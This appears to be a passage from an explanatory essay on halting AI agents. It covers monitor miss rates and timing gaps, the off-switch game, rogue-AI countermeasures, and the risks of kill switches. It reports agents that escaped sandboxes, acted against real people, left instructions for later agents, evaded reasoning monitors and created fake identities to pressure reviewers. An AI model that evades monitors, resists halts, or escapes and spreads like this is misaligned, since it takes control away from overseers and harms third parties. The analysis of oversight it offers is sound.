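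The monitoring also tended to miss the same attacks each time. Half of the attacks, 20 in all, escaped ten times in a row. If the monitoring had a 50% chance of catching each attack on every try, only about one in a thousand would escape that often. Running the same monitor again therefore adds little protection against those 20, much as a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the first.

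Earlier tests had gone much better. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a language-model supervisor that checks what the company's internal coding agents do. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, 98% of 46 others and all 37 in a simple set from AISI. The most likely explanation for the gap is that older models had generated much of the attack material for the earlier tests. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence about what a newer and more careful agent could get past the supervisor.

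A monitor can also miss an action because it isn't running at the time. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, the supervisor runs on at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands. Each check covers everything the agent has done so far, so a long run is unlikely to go entirely unchecked. If checks fall at random on a tenth of actions, a run of 20 actions has an 88% chance of getting at least one. But any particular action has only a 10% chance of being checked when it happens, and a later check may come after the damage.

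All these figures come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more of these signs and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz expects reasoning monitors to have little value soon where they matter most, though he grants that they can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they also have access to the model's actions.

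OpenAI reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in a change log to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a halt mechanism's monitor raises no alarms, the agent may be behaving well, or the monitor may be failing to detect what the agent does.

### Where the time goes

Even a monitor that notices everything takes time. The delay between the first harmful act and the stop is a sum:

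total delay = detection + decision + transmission + execution

An external halt has four stages. Detection ends when an alert goes out, decision ends when somebody orders a stop, transmission ends when the order reaches the actuator, and execution ends when the target has stopped.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives targets for the first two. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only transmission and execution because, as CIOL points out, the clock starts when the stop instruction arrives.

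If each stage takes its full allowance, the total is 3,635 seconds, and Control Room accounts for about 1% of it. The table applies this to the company in the running example, assuming its agent deletes 50 customer records a second and needs the model's output for each small batch.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Transmission and execution | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People decide, and a system like Control Room stops the agent | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 181,750 |
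| People decide, and a card like Sentry stops the agent | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Milliseconds | 180,000 |
| The monitor orders the stop itself, through a system like Control Room | 30 minutes | None | 35 seconds | 91,750 |
| The card recognises a forbidden request and blocks it | Milliseconds | None | Milliseconds | 1 at most |

Replacing a 35-second actuator with one that takes milliseconds saves 1,750 of 181,750 records. A faster actuator is worthwhile only after the operator has reduced the time needed for detection and decision, or for violations obvious enough that a machine can detect them immediately.

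The real detection time may be longer than the table allows. OpenAI's 30 minutes start when its monitors flag something, and the monitors don't check continuously. For its most advanced training runs, a reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Under that schedule, an act just after one check could go unreviewed for half an hour.

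The early stages have sometimes gone faster than the targets. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to end the run by hand. Control Room shortens whatever part of that time staff spent carrying out the decision to end the run, but not the time they spent making it.

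OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running, and the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape. No outsider has published a check of this result. A total delay of an hour would have been short enough to prevent the breach of Hugging Face, which came more than a day later, but it would be far too long for an agent that can do its damage in minutes.

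The obvious remedy is to trigger the halt automatically instead of relying on a person. OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). By November, it was letting its monitoring model stop some experiments without waiting for a human, depending on how serious the case was, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*.

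False alarms make it difficult to let a monitor halt agents by itself. Anthropic's supervisor flags around 10,000 items a week, or about one a minute. If every flag halted an agent, the company's agents would get hardly anything done. Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million runs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one halt in a hundred would be justified. An operator can let the monitor stop an agent automatically for a few unmistakable violations, but most alarms need further investigation by another program or a person.

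### The off-switch game

People who judge these alarms make mistakes, partly because nearly everything they review is harmless. Anthropic's coding agents usually ask an employee before running an unfamiliar command. Anthropic considers this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, because employees almost never find anything malicious and have grown less careful. Most employees approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

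*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors, examines whether an agent has any reason to accept a fallible person's judgement. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action worth some amount u to a human. The robot wants what the human wants but is uncertain about u. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

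Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average, so the best the robot can do alone is switch itself off, for 0. If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human permits the action when it is worth +10 and prevents it when it is worth −20. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A robot like this has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone, because the human's decision carries information the robot lacks.

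The advantage shrinks as the robot grows more confident, and it can disappear when the human makes mistakes. Let the chances be 95% and 5%, and let the human judge wrongly a fifth of the time. Acting alone is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. Deferring is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

so the robot does better, by its own reckoning, if it ignores the switch. With these chances, deferring is the better choice only if the human errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

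The robot's estimate may be wrong. If the true chances were still 60% and 40%, acting alone would be worth −2 and deferring to the same careless human would be worth 3.2. An overconfident robot would act, leaving the human worse off by 5.2. So an operator can want an agent to defer even when the agent, reasoning correctly from mistaken beliefs, concludes that deferring has no benefit.

The model also assumes that the robot wants what the human wants. An agent with a different goal gains nothing from the operator's better judgement, because that judgement serves the operator's goal. If a halt would keep the agent from finishing its task, it has a reason to avoid the halt, even if it doesn't fear being switched off. According to OpenAI, the agents in July treated restrictions as obstacles to an assigned challenge.

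Separate hardware limits how an agent can avoid a halt, but it doesn't change any of these payoffs, so any motive to avoid one remains. An agent that can't reach the relay can still affect whether anyone uses it, through the evidence the agent produces and the person who reads that evidence. If the agent has a motive to keep running, making the relay harder to reach makes those two routes relatively more attractive.

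### Why people hesitate

One such route is persuasion. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake online identities to try to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a public software project. Those people were deciding whether to approve code, not whether to halt a system, but an engineer with 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm is in a similar position, and the agent's own explanation may be the quickest one available. Guillotine requires several administrators to vote, which makes persuasion harder, but they may all make the same mistake if they read the same explanation.

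People's dependence on an agent can keep them from halting it, even if the agent doesn't try to persuade them. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that work built around a model could stop overnight if the model became unavailable. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to rely on a single model. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. An operator who has never tried a halt can't know what else will stop with the agent, which is a reason to hesitate when a halt is needed.

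Developers have money at stake too. Bensinger (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the promise of agents running around the clock is central to investors' confidence in AI. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's output adds about 20% to the computing cost of producing it. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

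Companies sometimes pause training despite commercial pressure. In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. After the September escape, it again paused this kind of training for its most advanced models. These pauses were expensive, but they followed incidents that OpenAI already knew about, so they are poor evidence of how it would treat an ambiguous alarm on a profitable service.

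A company might wait too long to halt a system without being reckless, because it bears only part of the harm. Suppose a halt costs the company $200,000 in lost work and could prevent $10 million in harm. Halting is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2%. But if nine-tenths of the harm would fall on other people, as much of it did on Hugging Face, the company would lose only $1 million. Counting only its own losses, it should wait until the chance exceeds 20%. An alarm with a 10% chance of being real would therefore justify a halt for society but not for the company. Legal liability could close this gap by making the company pay for the harm it causes. So could giving someone else the power to order the halt.

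### Who would hold the switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced in late July 2026, would do that in part. According to The Indian Express (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so when necessary. The bill had stalled by 20 September and is still pending in the House. Lieu wanted it passed this year, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

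Congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name. Kean said when announcing the bill that humans must remain in control of complex AI systems, but that statement does not specify which humans. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act of 15 September, would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. ITPro reports that any such bill could take months to become law.

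On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety and to consider a kill switch as one option. Nearly two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches. The order starts a study and does not yet give anyone in the state a kill switch.

Until one of these efforts produces a law, developers decide when to halt their own models. Moving the decision to a government department would reduce the commercial reluctance to halt, because the department loses no revenue when a model stops. It would also slow the decision, because an urgent warning might have to pass from the company's monitor to its staff, then to officials, and back to the company as an order. The department would also need staff who can tell a real alarm from a false one.

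The department would still depend on what the company told it, and the company on what its monitors had gathered from the agent. Outside inspection could shorten that chain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent auditors with the same access as employees to models still in development, The Indian Express reports. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done something similar on a small scale, spending three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and finding several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about, according to Axios. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

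## When an external halt works but harm continues

Even if the monitor raises an alarm in time, an engineer believes it, and the relay cuts power to the agent's server, the harm may continue. The agent may also be running somewhere else, or it may already have sent something that can't be recalled. Stopping or restarting it may also cause damage. And because the agent can't resist the switch, anyone who steals control of the switch can shut the agent down too.

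### Copies outside the halt's reach

A halt has a scope problem when part of the target system is outside the machines, accounts and services that the halt can act on. If the agent has copied its harness to a rented server, the relay stops one copy while the other keeps running. This can happen even if nothing has escaped, because powerful AI systems run across many computers and, as Axios points out, there is no single plug to pull.

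Missing one copy can undo a halt. If there are 20 copies, and the operator has an independent 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a surviving copy can make more, the operator has to start again.

A harness that can switch suppliers, as Nguyen describes in USA Today, also keeps working after a halt at any one of them. A downloadable model may have no supplier, because anyone who has the weights can run it on their own hardware. The developer then cannot stop it by withdrawing access.

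The EU's machinery rules require that when machines work together, their stop controls can also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. The company can't list every machine an agent might copy itself to, but it can block something all the copies need. If the customer database rejects the agent's credentials, no copy can use them to delete records, whichever model it uses and wherever it runs. This protects only the company's own database, so the company also has to limit copying in advance by controlling which machines the agent can reach or rent.

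### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer thought that pulling the plug in one building could be trivially easy, but told USA Today that a global halt might mean shutting down the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that option and two others. The study assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent catastrophic threat. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice, which excludes cutting the power to particular data centres.

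One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power would probably be better wherever authorities can identify where the AI is running.

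Shutting down the internet would be hard because it has few central points. Authorities could try to make the largest networks stop directing traffic, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, would be more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have American headquarters. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

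Physical disconnection would be more robust, but the internet has over 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but considers it impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Each copy would keep running on its own machine, and people would have to find the copies without the internet. Nguyen's view that the shutdown guarantees a halt is therefore too optimistic.

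The last option is to use other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing resources the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need as much independence as its target to compete with it, and people might then lose control of both.

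Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The study is preliminary, and its conditions rule out some of the most practical measures. Its findings are good evidence against relying on a single worldwide switch, but not against using many local halts that governments and companies have agreed on in advance.

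### Effects already released

A halt can't undo an effect that no longer depends on the target system. An email stays in the recipient's inbox after the sender's computer loses power, and published code stays on every machine that has downloaded it.

In the July 2026 tests at AISI, staff gave the agents internet access to measure their hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July, and continued intermittently. By the time staff intervened, agents had sent messages to strangers and proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

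Ending the runs did not remove any of this. AISI had to work with GitHub to delete what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. One agent had posted public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. In such a case, ending the first agent's run would not end its influence on later agents.

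AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but this was due less to the halt than to a project maintainer who refused the malicious code and a member of the public who was suspicious of it and opened it in a sealed-off environment. The tests were unusual because staff had turned off the developers' misuse filters and some tasks wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave like this, but it clearly shows how much cleanup can remain after a quick halt.

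Suppose the company lets its agent pay suppliers, and at noon the agent sends $40,000 to the wrong account. The relay cuts the power at 12:01, but the bank already has the instruction and can carry it out without the agent. Whether the money comes back now depends on the bank and the recipient.

The best remedy is to delay the release. A separate payment service could hold each instruction for D minutes, and the halt could cancel everything the service still holds. If the agent sends r dollars a minute to wrong accounts, and the halt comes L minutes after the first payment, the amount that gets away is

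r × (L − D)

or nothing if D is at least L. At $1,000 a minute and a delay of 60 minutes, the company loses $60,000 with no hold, $15,000 with a hold of 45 minutes and nothing with a hold of an hour. The hold has to be as long as detection, decision and execution together, and honest suppliers wait just as long for their money.

The payment service must be beyond the agent's control, and the halt must also cancel held payments. If the halt only stops the agent, the service will send the remaining payments on schedule. For messages and code, a check before release can serve the same purpose as holding payments. AISI is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and finer controls on what its agents can reach over the internet.

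### Systems with no safe off state

Some systems are dangerous when they stop. A drone that loses power in flight falls on whatever is below. If the relay opens while the company's agent is moving customer records between two databases, some customers may end up in both and others in neither.

Machine builders distinguish three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for the company's robots. Schneider Electric calls a category 0 stop "uncontrolled" because it cuts power to the motion, and a category 1 stop "controlled" because the machine uses power to stop. Comparisons between these stops and halting an agent are only approximate.

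| Category | What happens to a machine | Closest equivalent for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | The relay opens, or the kernel sends SIGKILL |
| 1 | It stops under control and then loses power | The operator sends SIGTERM, waits some seconds and sends SIGKILL |
| 2 | It stops under control and keeps its power | The hypervisor suspends the virtual machine |

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-replaced edition of the emergency-stop standard, allows category 0 or 1 for emergency stops, depending on the risk assessment. The stop must override every other function but must not impair equipment for freeing trapped people. The EU rules require an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". They also exempt machines for which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk.

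A controlled stop is usually less disruptive, but it takes longer and requires more parts to work. With SIGTERM, those parts include the harness itself. The company can avoid both problems by separating the stop from the cleanup. The kernel can end the harness immediately, and the database can then undo any transfer the agent had not finished.

Some jobs must continue after the agent doing them is halted, so a replacement has to take over. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a kill switch could sacrifice AI's potential to defend against cyberattacks. If an agent were defending a company's network during an attack, halting it without a substitute would help the attacker.

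### The Chernobyl shutdown

A halt can also make the danger worse before it makes it better. At the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986, an emergency shutdown began just before the surge of power that destroyed the reactor. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how the shutdown could have contributed:

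1. The reactor's control rods absorbed neutrons, the particles that sustain the chain reaction. Most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does.
2. When operators raised a rod fully, its graphite sat in the middle of the reactor core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it.
3. In a shutdown, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed this water out of the way.
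4. The bottom of the core therefore lost some of its neutron-absorbing water before the absorbing part of the rod could get there, and the reaction in that region sped up.

The size of this effect depended on the state of the reactor. Operators had raised almost all the rods, and the reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were proceeding almost independently. Extra heat turned more water to steam, which sped up the reaction further. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The IAEA group did not know for certain what started the surge, but it judged that the rods' initial effect was "probably a decisive contributory factor".

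Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Apparently many people believed the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

Ordinary testing could not have found this flaw safely, since nobody should put a reactor into such a state to see whether it shuts down. The group thought an independent review of the design would surely have found the reactor's deficiencies. The company can test more freely, but a monthly test on an idle agent won't show what happens when the relay opens under full load. The company should rehearse that case on copies of its databases and have someone other than the designers work out which states would make a halt harmful.

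### Restarting after a halt

Work can pile up while a system is stopped. In March 2026, a circuit breaker at OpenAI, a software safeguard, had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. According to OpenAI, releasing the breaker triggered all the queued changes at once, which took several inference engines out of service together. Customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand.

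The breaker had stopped the changes from taking effect, but it had not stopped other systems from requesting them. The company would have the same problem if its agent stayed off for a day while requests to delete records accumulated, because some customers would have changed their minds by the time it restarted. OpenAI planned safeguards against running large batches after a long pause, better detection of outdated information, and clearer displays of whether a breaker is active. The company could discard or recheck old requests and have the agent process the remaining ones a few at a time. It should also cancel held payments during a halt, because a payment service that only paused them could send them all when it restarted.

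### The switch as a target

A halt that nothing in the system can override is a good defence against a misbehaving agent, but it also works when someone seizes control of it or triggers it by mistake. Vermeer lists a built-in kill switch as desirable but possibly optional for digital vermin, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against the vermin.

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export. These might include periodic checks of a chip's location. Some commentators and policymakers were also proposing switches that could disable chips remotely. NVIDIA has made the most prominent case against such switches.

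In August, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a remote switch built into a chip would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The company's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so the damage could extend far beyond AI companies. NVIDIA compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government project that offered encryption but gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust. NVIDIA did not object to a feature that erases a lost phone remotely, because the owner chooses and controls it.

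NVIDIA had a commercial interest in opposing new rules for its chips, but its point about a single point of failure is sound. Anyone who steals a key that can disable a million chips can disable them all. The comparison with Clipper is weaker, because an off switch doesn't have to give anyone access to a user's data. The argument about control also doesn't rule out switches that owners operate themselves.

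One reply from supporters of chip controls is that some controls can't stop a chip at all. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that software for verifying a chip's location would not be a kill switch, because it could not disable the chip or change its performance. This answers the objection to location checks but not to real off switches.

Petrie, who proposes an off switch, accepts that the security blocks must not become a way to block legitimate use. The design's split keys and backups guard against theft and loss, but not against key holders who agree to abuse their power. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), another proposal for controls in AI chips, also discusses concerns about government control and abuse by third parties.

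Voting also protects against stolen credentials and mistakes, but it makes a genuine halt harder to achieve. Suppose a thief has an independent 5% chance of obtaining the credentials of each of Guillotine's seven administrators. If any one administrator could order a halt alone, the thief would have a 30% chance of being able to do so. Requiring three votes, as Guillotine does, reduces that chance to 0.4%. But if each administrator independently has a 50% chance of responding, it also reduces the chance of a genuine halt from 99% to 77%.

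Local control limits the damage from a stolen switch, because someone who breaks into the company's locked room can stop one server but not a million chips. However, a local switch doesn't help if the operator refuses to use it, which is one reason some lawmakers want the government to be able to order a halt.

### The price of failing closed

If a halt mechanism fails closed, an attacker can easily stop the system by disabling the mechanism. An accidental failure has the same effect. A permission server that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and jobs that need fresh permission for every request are down for those hours too.

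Permissions that last longer reduce this problem but make halts slower. Control Room's delay of up to 35 seconds favours safety. Petrie's licences might last for days, which favours availability and leaves time to deliver new ones by another route if the connection breaks.

How long a permission should last depends on what happens when the system stops. If a research agent loses its permission by mistake, the company loses some work, so a short permission makes sense. A chip in a medical scanner may be in use on a patient when its permission runs out, so it needs a much longer one or no remote switch at all. Under the EU rules, a lost connection must not make a machine dangerous. A saw can comply by stopping, but a drone has to land first.
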